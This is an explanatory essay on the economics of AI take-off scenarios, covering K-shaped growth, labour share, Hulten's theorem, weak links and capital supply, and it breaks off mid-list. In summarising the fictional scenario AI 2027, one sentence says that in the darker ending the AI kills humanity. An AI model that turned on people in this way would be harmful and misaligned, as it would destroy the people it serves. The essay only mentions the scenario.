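# Economic assumptions in AI take-off scenarios: K-shaped growth, concentrated productivity gains and demand from wealthy households

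## What a K-shaped AI scenario assumes

Growth is K-shaped when the incomes or spending of one group rise while those of another stagnate or fall, so their lines on a chart diverge like the arms of a K. In some scenarios of rapid AI progress, AI speeds up economic growth far beyond its historical rate (a "take-off"), and most of the gains go to owners of capital and a few highly paid people. Office workers in these scenarios fall behind, in-person services such as care and repair become more expensive, and spending by the rich sustains the growth. Each of these is an economic assumption that can be quantified and tested.

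### Where the idea comes from

The term "K-shaped" dates from 2020, when economists were debating which letter the recovery from the pandemic recession would resemble. A V meant a sharp fall and a quick rebound, a U a slower return, and an L a fall followed by stagnation. Rogelberg, Roytburg and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Economists agree*, trace the K to an anonymous Twitter account called Ivan the K, whose owner asked why nobody was discussing a recovery in which some things would bounce back and others would not. Authers (2025), in *How the K-Shaped Recovery Went Pear-Shaped*, points to the same account. Peter Atwater, an economist who teaches at William & Mary, saw the label on social media and popularized it. According to William & Mary's *W&M professor brings K-shaped clarity back to market discussion* (2025), Atwater had noticed a gap in confidence between people who could work from home,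 who soon felt better, and hospital workers, supermarket clerks and factory workers, who felt worse.

In the original K, office workers were on the upper arm. An AI scenario moves many of them to the lower arm and leaves the upper one to shareholders and a small group of top earners. Evidence about the first K therefore does not apply to the second without further argument.

The gap between the arms of the K can also narrow. Rugaber (2025), in *The K-shaped economy means inflation hurts at the bottom*, cites Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis figures on inflation-adjusted wages. In 2023 and 2024 the wages of the lowest-paid quarter of American workers grew by 3.9% a year, faster than the 3.1% of the best-paid quarter, and talk of a K died down. It returned in 2025, when wages grew by 1.5% for the lowest-paid quarter and 2.4% for the best-paid. Changes in the tightness of the job market can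 apparently produce or erase a K within a couple of years, with or without AI.

The argument that an economy could run comfortably on the spending of the rich predates the term "K-shaped". It comes from *Plutonomy*, by the Citigroup equity strategists Kapur, Macleod and Singh (2005), who used the word for economies in which a wealthy few drive growth and do much of the buying. They included the United States, Britain and Canada in this group, and noted that in 2000 the richest 1% of American households received about 20% of all income, nearly as much as the bottom 60% together.

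Their central example has five groups of households, each earning $20 and saving 10% of it, so together they earn $100 and spend $90. The top group's income then rises to $60, while each other group's falls to $10. If the top group lowers its saving rate to 5% and the others save 11%, total spending rises to $92.60, although four-fifths of households have lost half their income.

The scenario depends on that lower saving rate. With the others saving 11%, the top group must save no more than about 9.3% of its income to keep total spending at $90. If it saved 20%, spending would drop to $83.60. Kapur and colleagues supported the claim that the rich save less as income becomes more concentrated with estimates by Dean Maki and Michael Palumbo, which put the saving rate of the top fifth of American households at 8% in 1992 and minus 2% in 2000. But 2000 was the peak of a stock market boom, and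 the strategists themselves thought that saving fell because of both the boom and concentrated incomes, since the long rise in share prices in the 1950s and 1960s, when incomes were more equal, had no such effect.

A few months later, Kapur, Macleod and Singh (2006) explained the role of wealth more clearly in *Revisiting Plutonomy*. They calculated that the net worth of the richest tenth had risen from 6.2 times their annual income in 1995 to 8.4 times in 2004, and argued that people whose wealth grows by itself have less need to save. An AI scenario that borrows this argument must therefore assume both high incomes at the top and asset prices that keep rising. The strategists were writing for investors and advised them to buy shares in luxury firms. They also listed things that could end a plutonomy, including higher taxes, a backlash from workers and a collapse in wealth.

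### Income and spending

Statisticians can count national income from two sides, because every dollar that someone spends on output is a dollar that someone else earns. Leaving aside some details of taxes and depreciation:

wages + capital income = consumption + investment + government purchases + net exports

Capital income means profits, interest and rent. Investment means spending on new buildings, machines, software and data centres, plus any change in stocks of unsold goods. It does not include buying shares. Net exports are exports minus imports.

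Suppose an economy produces $100 of output. Workers earn $60 and owners of capital earn $40. Spending on that output consists of $68 of consumption, $18 of investment, $17 of government purchases and net exports of minus $3. AI then raises output to $120, while wages fall to $54 and capital income rises to $66. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to define two terms that any K-shaped AI scenario uses.

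The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, falls here from 60% to 45%. The share can fall even when wages rise. If wages had risen to $66, workers would be 10% better off, but the labour share would still have dropped to 55%.

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. If it is 0.9 for workers and 0.3 for owners, the workers' $6 loss cuts consumption by $5.40 and the owners' $26 gain adds $7.80. Consumption rises by only $2.40, while output rises by $20. The other $17.60 of demand has to come from investment, government or foreign buyers. If it all came from investment, investment would have to rise from $18 to $35.60. For consumption alone to absorb the extra output, owners would have to spend almost 98 cents of every extra dollar.

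Output always equals spending in the national accounts because unsold goods count as investment in inventories, so this accounting identity doesn't show that anyone wanted to buy the extra output. When planned spending is too low to buy what the economy can produce, which economists call a demand shortfall, firms accumulate unsold goods, cut production and lay people off, and output and spending end up equal at a lower level.

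A third term, the elasticity of substitution, helps determine how income divides in the first place. It measures how readily firms or buyers switch between things when relative prices change. If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to human labour and the elasticity is 2, firms use about 20% more AI per hour of human work, and their spending on AI grows relative to their wage bill. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 5% more, and spending on AI shrinks relative to the wage bill because the lower price outweighs the extra use. When the elasticity is below one, AI and labour are complements, and cheaper AI raises the share of income that goes to workers. The same reasoning applies to a household choosing between cheap digital goods and a haircut.

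### Five assumptions

A K-shaped AI scenario needs all of the following:

1. Output grows fast.
2. Most of the gains go to owners of capital or to top earners.
3. Displaced workers find new jobs slowly, or find worse ones.
4. Services that people deliver in person become dearer relative to other things.
5. Spending by the rich, or investment, replaces the spending that workers lose along with their wages.

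Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, and the result is a different scenario each time.

Powerful AI does not guarantee fast growth. Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a low-productivity future in which adoption is slow and mostly confined to large firms, AI saves some labour without enabling much that is new, and displaced workers move into less productive jobs. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* argues that inertia and the difficulty of adopting new technology will probably slow the change outside a few sectors such as software. The economy can still be K-shaped when growth is slow, but the gains become nearly zero-sum. Owners gain roughly what workers lose, and there is little new income to tax or spend.

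If the gains instead spread widely, the scenario is an ordinary boom. Brynjolfsson and Unger cite a study of about 5,000 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity most among the newest and least skilled. If employers shared such gains, pay could become more equal. But wages can also become more unequal while labour's share of income stays stable. Kapur and colleagues found that the rise in the very highest American incomes since the mid-1980s had come mainly from large salaries, which count as labour income. A scenario writer therefore has to specify whether the gains are concentrated among owners of capital or among the highest-paid workers.

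If workers displaced by AI move quickly into jobs that pay about as well, owners still pull ahead, but nobody's income falls and the lower arm of the K stays flat or rises a little. If they move slowly or into worse jobs, the lower arm can fall without a rise in unemployment. In the unequal future that Brynjolfsson and Unger describe, there is no mass joblessness, but people whose industries AI has upended crowd into low-paid work as hospital orderlies, nannies and doormen.

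That outcome is hard to reconcile with rising service prices. More people looking for work as nannies should lower nannies' pay, and so the price of hiring one. For the price to rise, something has to hold pay up. Licences and long training might keep newcomers out, as in nursing, or demand from rich households might grow faster than the supply of workers. Employers might also have to match rising pay in other jobs, which is the usual reason services with slow productivity growth get more expensive (the Baumol effect), but that pressure is weak when displaced office workers are competing for jobs. A scenario in which many former office workers move into care work while care becomes much more expensive therefore needs to include a reason for the price increase. If service prices don't rise, a low wage buys more than the scenario suggests, and the rich get cheap household help.

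Finally, if neither the rich nor investors fill the gap in spending, the boom turns into a slump. Citrini Research wrote a widely read story in which layoffs and falling spending feed each other with "no natural brake". Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) questioned whether companies could cut jobs that fast and whether the US government would fail to intervene.

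The two arms of the K also depend on each other, because spending at the top rests partly on profits from selling to everyone else. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, told Rugaber that layoffs could make middle- and lower-income households cut back, which would reduce sales and advertising revenue at the big technology companies and lead them to cut the AI investment that had been holding the economy up. Perkins thought it more likely that tax refunds and lower interest rates would support growth in 2026.

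Government could also make up the shortfall in demand by taxing profits to fund cash transfers, most of which recipients would spend. This might keep consumption from becoming K-shaped, though wealth still would.

### Stories and models

Some scenario writers tell a story, choosing each event because it seems plausible given the last. Others write down equations, pick values for quantities such as the elasticity of substitution, and compute the results.

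*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario with two endings, in which a company called OpenBrain develops AI that surpasses humans at everything. (The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, according to a note added afterwards.) The scenario covers the economy only briefly. Share prices rise 30% in 2026 while junior programmers struggle, and by July 2027 companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers. In the more hopeful ending, GDP soars, people lose their jobs, and wealth inequality has risen sharply by 2029. Taxes on AI companies fund a generous basic income, but scarce goods such as Manhattan penthouses become even harder for ordinary people to afford. In the darker ending, most people also receive a basic income that lets them live in luxury, before the AI kills them.

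Kokotajlo and colleagues are fairly explicit about who ends up with the wealth. They give no path for wages, consumer prices or household spending, and they hardly discuss who buys the output, because the state hands out the money. Their take-off scenario therefore has K-shaped wealth but does not assume that the rich sustain consumption.

Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston in October 2024, gave 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters three scenarios. The scenarios specified only what AI could do by 2030, from improved chatbots to systems that outperform humans at all cognitive work. Participants had to work out distribution and demand themselves. In the scenario with the most capable AI, some imagined 40% unemployment and a shrinking labour share. When the same people forecast what they expected by 2030, they predicted a roughly stable labour share. The two answers are compatible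 because the forecasts were not conditional on the scenarios, but they show how much the more dramatic outcomes depended on the assumed capability.

Computed scenarios make more of their assumptions explicit. For example, the extreme case in the Anthropic Institute's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32% higher by 2030, a figure that has to come from stated inputs. A model that includes both labour and capital also has to divide the income between them. Many models are weakest on demand. In a standard growth model, whatever households do not spend becomes investment, so the missing $17.60 in the earlier example would automatically become new machines and data centres, whether or not any firm expected to sell what they produced.

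## Setting how fast output grows

A scenario writer first has to choose how much faster output grows with AI than without it. Economists usually start with AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and then work out how much extra investment follows.

### From tasks to productivity

The usual starting point is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When the cost of an activity falls, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the percentage fall in cost times the activity's share of total spending. A 10% saving on an activity that makes up 1% of spending therefore raises productivity by 0.1%.

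Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three co-authors apply the theorem to AI in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of their instances done with AI × gain on each instance

A task is a type of work, such as reviewing contracts, and an instance is the review of one contract. Tasks count in proportion to what employers pay people to do them. The gain is a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 means the same money buys 57% more work or, equivalently, each piece of work costs 36% less.

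In the middle one of their three scenarios for 2030, workers start with 60% of national income, AI affects 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks, and the gain is 0.45:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

AI therefore affects only 7.2% of the economy's costs, and productivity rises by about 3%. The theorem is accurate only for small changes. The exact solution is a 2.9% rise, because as work becomes cheaper it takes up a smaller share of spending, so further savings on it matter less.

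The same multiplication explains some very low forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports that Acemoglu limits AI's reach to about 5% of output. An average saving of 14% on that 5% produces the forecast. A higher forecast requires a wider reach or a larger saving.

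### Three scenarios for 2030

The table shows the main inputs to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and its results for output. Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year.

| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of their instances done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain on each instance (log) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
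| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% to 90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, above the no-AI path | | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock, above the no-AI path | | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP, above the no-AI path | | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

American growth during the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7% in 1999, so even the substantial scenario would mean faster growth. At 15.4% a year, income per person would double about every five years.

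The starting value for the share of tasks AI affects comes from a measure of how people use Anthropic's model Claude at work, which gives half weight to cases where Claude only assists. The share of instances starts at 10%. This is based on a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of American firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI, but it is lower than the survey figures because firms that use AI do so for only some of their work. The gains of 0.30 to 0.45 reflect field trials and experience at leading firms.

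The values for 2030 are assumptions. The range for tasks spans published ratings of what language models could do. The authors assumed that adoption would be slower than it was for recent chatbots, since earlier technologies took decades to spread.

Both starting shares are based on data from late 2025. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) gives a later Census figure that a quarter of American businesses use AI. If the share of instances had grown in the same proportion, it would be about 14% by the end of 2026. At that date, the share is also about 14% in the extreme scenario and 12.5% in the substantial one. This is weak evidence for the extreme scenario, because the 10% was a rough judgement and new adopters may use AI for very little. The three paths diverge almost entirely after 2027.

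In every scenario GDP rises by much more than productivity. In the substantial scenario, firms respond to AI by building more data centres and other capital, until the capital stock is 13.8% larger than it would otherwise have been. Capital's share of income is 40%, so this adds about 5.5% to output (0.4 × 13.8%), on top of the 3.1% from productivity. Slightly higher unemployment then reduces output a little.

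The GDP results therefore depend heavily on the capital supply elasticity, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when its rental price rises by 1%. The paper sets it at 3. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 32% with that value, by 21% with an elasticity of 1, and by 43% with unlimited capital at the old price. The paper acknowledges that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less capital than an elasticity of 3 implies, but defends the choice because investors all over the world finance computing capacity and builders can finish it in a year or two.

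The authors also surveyed American adults about the inputs, such as which tasks AI will be able to do by 2030 and how much time it saves. They ran the model separately on each of the 3,259 complete sets of answers. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario, but the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. Because the model multiplies the inputs, moderate disagreement about each one produces large disagreement about growth.

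### Why the hardest tasks hold growth back

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. When the elasticity is below one, a large amount of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another, and economists call the scarce tasks weak links. The choice of elasticity matters little when AI does 4% of the work but a great deal when it does most of it.

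Suppose that people do all the work in an economy and divide their time evenly among many equally important tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task:

output = 1 ÷ the average of (1 ÷ amount of each task)

With one unit of every task, output is 1. If machines then do half of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, 1 ÷ amount falls to zero for those tasks, so its average across all tasks falls to a half and output doubles. The workers who used to do those tasks can move to the other half, which doubles the amount of each remaining task. The average then falls to a quarter and output reaches 4. Output can't rise further until people get better at the remaining tasks or machines take over some of them.

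For any elasticity σ below one, making a share β of tasks free multiplies output by at most (1 ÷ (1 − β)) raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 − σ). With an elasticity of 0.5, freeing 90% of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will not speed up much until machines can do the vast majority of tasks, because most of the gain comes from the last few.

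Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an even lower elasticity of 0.3. Their evidence includes the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com era and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen as they became cheaper. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes the same point by quoting Jones, who says that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

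Jones and Tonetti then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at certain kinds of work. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. If AI took over cognitive work worth a third of GDP, GDP would rise by a little under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5.

These estimates are low because the calculation holds everything else fixed, which leaves displaced workers idle. In the example, cognitive work is half of all paid work. If everyone who had been doing it moved into the other half, the same method would give gains of about 48% and 100%. Much of the growth from automation therefore depends on whether displaced workers find other useful work.

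Jones and Tonetti also run two simulations of the future. In the first, machines keep improving relative to people at the average pace since 1950. Growth rises slowly, to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030, and around 2060, when machines have taken over the last weak links, income becomes infinite, a point economists call a singularity. In practice, something outside the model would limit growth before then.

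Neither simulation should be read as a forecast. The fast one starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. The slow one relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement the two economists themselves call heroic. They estimate that machines have been improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

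Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, but part of it is about timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a critique of Jones, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The gap comes mainly from Bayesian Investor expecting automation sooner.

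Weak links also limit how high output can rise more than how fast it rises. A fourfold rise over ten years would mean growth of about 15% a year, as fast as in the extreme scenario, even if growth then fell back to normal. Erdil and Besiroglu make this argument in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), where they consider bottlenecks a fairly weak objection to a boom because the temporary gains could be massive even if large parts of the economy never automate. A scenario that ends in 2030 or 2035 can therefore combine weak links with very fast growth if automation is fast enough.

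### When machines can do everything

If machines can do every task, including building more machines, there are no human weak links left. Part of each year's output goes into new machines, which raise the next year's output, and no shortage of workers slows the process down. In the simplest version in Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, capital and output grow together:

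growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

If people save 25% of output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of the capital wears out, then growth is

0.25 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 7.5% a year

and the economy doubles in size in less than ten years.

Full automation does not guarantee even that much growth. In the no-AI economy of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, it takes about $3.50 of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, so each dollar of capital yields 29 cents. At that yield, with the same saving and depreciation, a fully automated economy would grow 2.1% a year, hardly different from today's rate. For much faster growth, either the new machines would have to produce much more per dollar than existing capital does, or people would have to save far more.

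A well-known estimate of 18% a year, by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, relies partly on extra saving. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, breaks it down. Each dollar of capital again yields 50 cents, depreciation is 10%, and households respond to high returns by investing 56% of everything the economy produces:

0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18%

Investment takes up most of output in such an economy, so spending by rich households could not be the main source of demand. Latham-Proença presents the 18% as a benchmark, not an empirical estimate.

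The same note estimates that growth would reach 12.1% if machines took over three-quarters of the tasks that people now do, and 7.7% if they took over half. But the underlying task model has an elasticity of one, so weak links hold growth back less than they would at 0.5 or 0.3. If Jones and Tonetti's evidence is right, growth under partial automation would be lower than these estimates.

Growth could also be faster than the simple formula implies. If technical progress keeps raising the output of each machine, the growth rate rises every year. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number one year and triple the next.

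Land, energy and minerals could stop this, but perhaps not soon. Owners of natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. In one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, landowners receive a fixed 5% of income. Growth then settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress, so progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year. The multiple is about 1.5 in an economy where labour limits growth. If machines cannot substitute for land as easily as this version assumes, growth eventually stalls.

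### Automating research

AI might speed up technical progress if it took over research as well as production. But ideas become harder to find. The estimates behind *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* imply that once the stock of ideas has doubled, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about seven times as much research.

In that model, AI-driven research contributes very little by 2030. Research receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so in the extreme scenario its budget grows by about a third, along with the economy. The annual growth of ideas rises from 1.67% to 2.02%. After a few years, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been. In the long run, an increase of that size in research would add about 10%, but that takes decades.

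The authors also leave out an important feedback. In their model, new ideas make workers more productive but do not help to automate anything. If AI speeds up its own development, the modeller has to add this effect by assuming a larger gain per task. The authors therefore describe their result for research as a likely lower bound.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include the missing feedback and get a very different answer. In their model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity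 within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

Korinek co-wrote both papers, so the gap has more to do with what each model includes than with rival beliefs about the economy. The second simulation assumes from the start that AI can do all software research. A scenario writer who wants research to drive growth before 2030 needs a reason to expect such AI soon, and must explain how better software would quickly lead to more factories, power stations and medicines.

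In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2025) ran many simulations of the years 2025 to 2045 using a wide range of inputs. The simulations compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers. On average, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster. The median difference was 2.6 points, so a minority of very fast runs pulled the average up. By 2045, GDP was about 3.6 times as large with agents as without, and in some runs it was larger by several orders of magnitude.

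The results depend strongly on how much research is automated. Economies in which AI made up at least 90% of researchers had a growth advantage of more than 15 percentage points by 2045, while a share of 10% to 50% made only a small difference. The other main influences were how much society invested in computing and how many AI workers a given amount of computing could run. In about 2% of the simulations, the world without agents grew faster because agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

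Sytsma meant the agent scenario as an upper bound. It assumes that AI workers can replace human ones perfectly and that each is at least as productive as a person, so it has no weak links. It also assumes that developers have solved AI safety and that the transition costs nothing. Even so, average growth with agents was about 4% to 6% a year, far below the extreme scenario's 15.4%.

### How quickly organizations adopt AI

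Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. Shenk traces the spread to different assumptions about how much difficult work AI will learn to do, how much institutions will slow its use, and whether it can automate innovation.

Shenk contrasts Acemoglu with Korinek. Acemoglu believes AI will struggle with work where success is hard to measure, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers. Korinek thinks work varies continuously in difficulty and AI will gradually manage the harder kinds. Shenk describes Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% as a 25-fold difference, but the 0.71% covers ten years and the 18% is a yearly rate, so the annual gap is about 250-fold. The 18% also depends on full automation, which Acemoglu does not expect within the decade, so the two men are mostly answering different questions.

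The investment bank Goldman Sachs and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, disagree mainly about how much institutions will slow the adoption of AI. Goldman expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, while the OECD's models barely reach 0.5. In medicine, for example, a system that reads scans better than most radiologists still needs regulatory approval, and hospitals need to know who will pay for it and who is liable when it misses a tumour. Electrification took 40 years and computerization took 20. Those who expect faster adoption reply that profits attract investment, and that AI can do some of the compliance work that slows adoption.

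In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Many office jobs combine both kinds of task, so a firm may have to redesign a job before AI can do much of it.

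In terms of Hulten's theorem, theirs is mainly an argument about the third number in the multiplication, the share of instances done with AI. Suppose that AI becomes as capable as in the extreme scenario, but organizations adopt it only as fast as in the modest one:

0.6 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.048

The productivity gain by 2030 is then about 5%, compared with roughly 14% under extreme adoption, using the same approximation. AI this capable would still have large effects, but most would come later, giving firms and workers more time to adjust.

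Slow adoption is a weaker constraint inside AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research as soon as they have trained it. Kapoor and his co-authors take the automation of AI research seriously, though they do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. If the feedback that Davidson and colleagues describe is strong, AI could keep improving rapidly while hospitals and law firms are still learning to use the previous year's models. Output would then grow slowly at first, and growth could speed up sharply once adoption caught up.

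## Dividing the gains between workers and owners of capital

After choosing a growth rate, a scenario writer divides the extra income between workers and owners of capital. This requires separate assumptions about wages and the labour share, because wages can rise while the labour share falls. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the labour share falls in all three scenarios, but whether wages rise or fall depends on how quickly firms can add capital.

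### How automation moves the labour share

Three effects determine the labour share in that model. The largest is the transfer of tasks from people to capital. When AI takes over a contract review, the employer pays the owners of the AI and its computers instead of a person, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper. New tasks for people offset part of this loss. The paper cites estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation from 1947 to 1987, but grew at about half its pace from 1987 to 2017.

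Workers recover some of the loss because tasks are complements. As automated tasks become cheaper, the tasks that people still do take up a larger share of total spending.

Automation increases firms' demand for machines, which raises the rental price of capital (the cost of using a machine for a year). Firms cannot easily do without the machines, so they spend more on them in total, and the labour share of income falls further.

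The table shows these effects for the substantial scenario in 2030, when AI does 12% of the work that people used to do. The 0.5 is one minus the elasticity of substitution.

| Effect | Calculation | Change in the labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks pass to capital | 12% × 75% automated × 75% not offset by new tasks | −6.8% |
| Human tasks take up more of spending | 0.5 × 9% of work automated × gain of 0.45 | +2.0% |
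| Capital becomes dearer | 0.5 × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 4.5% rise in rental price | −1.5% |
| Total | | −6.2% |

These are percentages of the share itself, so a labour share of 60% falls to about 56.4%. The paper's full simulation, which includes unemployment, gives 56.1%, a fall of about four points in four years. The American labour share fell only slightly more than that in the four decades after 1980. In the extreme scenario, where automation goes further and creates no new human tasks, the labour share falls to 45.2%.

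### Why wages depend on the supply of capital

Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, of which $40 pays for the use of capital and $60 goes to workers. A new technology then raises output to $105 with the same workers and machines. If capital still costs $40, competition between firms leaves $65 for workers. Firms may also buy more machines, but only if the added machines produce enough to cover their own cost, so buying them does not reduce what is left for workers.

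Caselli and Manning (2017) prove in *Robot Arithmetic* that better technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data show that investment goods have become relatively cheaper. The proof assumes competitive markets, a constant interest rate, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Even when the theorem holds, most workers can lose while a minority gain a lot, and the labour share can fall. The theorem compares economies that have finished adjusting to a technology, so it does not cover the years of transition.

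During those years capital can become dearer. If the cost of capital in the example rises from $40 to $46, workers are left with $59, less than they had before the invention. The Anthropic Institute paper expresses the same trade-off in percentages:

0.6 × change in wages + 0.4 × change in the rental price ≈ productivity gain

Each 1% rise in the rental price of capital lowers wages by two-thirds of a percent. In the substantial scenario, wages would rise 5.5% above the no-AI path if the rental price stayed the same. With the paper's capital supply elasticity of 3, the rental price rises by 4.6%, and wages rise only 1.9% above that path before accounting for unemployment.

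The paper reruns both scenarios with other elasticities and leaves everything else unchanged:

| Capital supply elasticity | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial: average wage, relative to the no-AI path | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Substantial: labour share | 55.1% | 56.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| Extreme: average wage, relative to the no-AI path | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
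| Extreme: labour share | 41.2% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 49.1% |
| Extreme: yearly net return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

The extreme scenario can therefore make the average worker 9% poorer or 30% richer with the same AI. The average worker breaks even at an elasticity a little below 2. Even with unlimited capital at the old price, as Caselli and Manning assume, the labour share falls by 11 percentage points, because the much larger capital stock earns more in total.

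An elasticity of 3 may be too high for a period as short as five years. The economists Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo used a long-run value twice as high, but their model takes decades to adjust, and they thought much of the evidence pointed to a lower value. The Anthropic Institute paper also leaves out the link between economic growth and interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand a higher return. The paper acknowledges that this could raise the return to capital substantially, which would leave less for wages. Caselli and Manning compare economies with zero growth, and they note that in standard models the interest rate depends on growth, so a constant interest rate is especially hard to defend in a take-off. The wage gains in the extreme scenario could easily turn into losses, at least by 2030.

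### So-so automation

Automation is most likely to lower wages when it replaces many workers but saves little money, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Owners of capital receive all the money that used to go to wages for the automated tasks, while the economy as a whole gains only the small saving.

Suppose AI in the substantial scenario spreads just as widely but cuts the cost of each piece of work by about 10% instead of 36%. By the paper's approximate formulas, the average wage would then be about 1.7% below the no-AI path, even with a capital supply elasticity of 3. The elasticity would have to exceed about 8.6 for wages to rise.

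In an example with larger losses, the paper keeps the substantial scenario's AI capabilities, adoption and savings, but assumes that 90% of AI use replaces the worker, no new human tasks appear, changing occupation is very hard, and the capital supply elasticity is 1. GDP in 2030 is then 7.2% higher than without AI, while total labour income is about 7% lower. Compensating cognitive workers for their losses would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

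Wages can fall in a take-off scenario without extraordinary AI. Mediocre AI that employers adopt widely can be worse for workers than AI that is much better at the same tasks.

### When automation nears completion

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model automation up to the point where machines can do every task. In their model, tasks differ in how much computation they require, and those that require the least are automated first. Once a task is automated, machines do it exactly as well as people.

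Automation raises wages at first because plentiful machines take over some of the work, people concentrate on the rest, and total output grows. But as machines become able to do more tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain, and each additional worker there adds less output. Eventually it makes sense to move some people back to tasks that machines can also do, and a worker then earns only what a machine doing the same work earns for its owner.

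The point at which this happens depends on how many machines there are:

automated share of tasks = machines ÷ (machines + workers)

Here one machine means enough capital to do one person's work. With ten machines per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91% of tasks. In an example with that ratio and strongly complementary tasks, wages rise faster and faster until about 80% of tasks are automated. They start to drop sharply at about 83% and fall by about 85% by the time automation reaches the threshold. Rising wages early in automation are therefore weak evidence against a later collapse.

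More machines per worker move the threshold up, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Suppose that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year and never quite finish. With the paper's parameter values, there are three long-run outcomes:

- If machines take over up to 9% of the remaining tasks a year, wages grow at twice that rate and the labour share settles at a constant level. At 1% a year, close to historical experience in this model, wages grow by 2%.
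- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly than output, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. (The paper's proposition gives a limit of one here, which appears to be a slip.)
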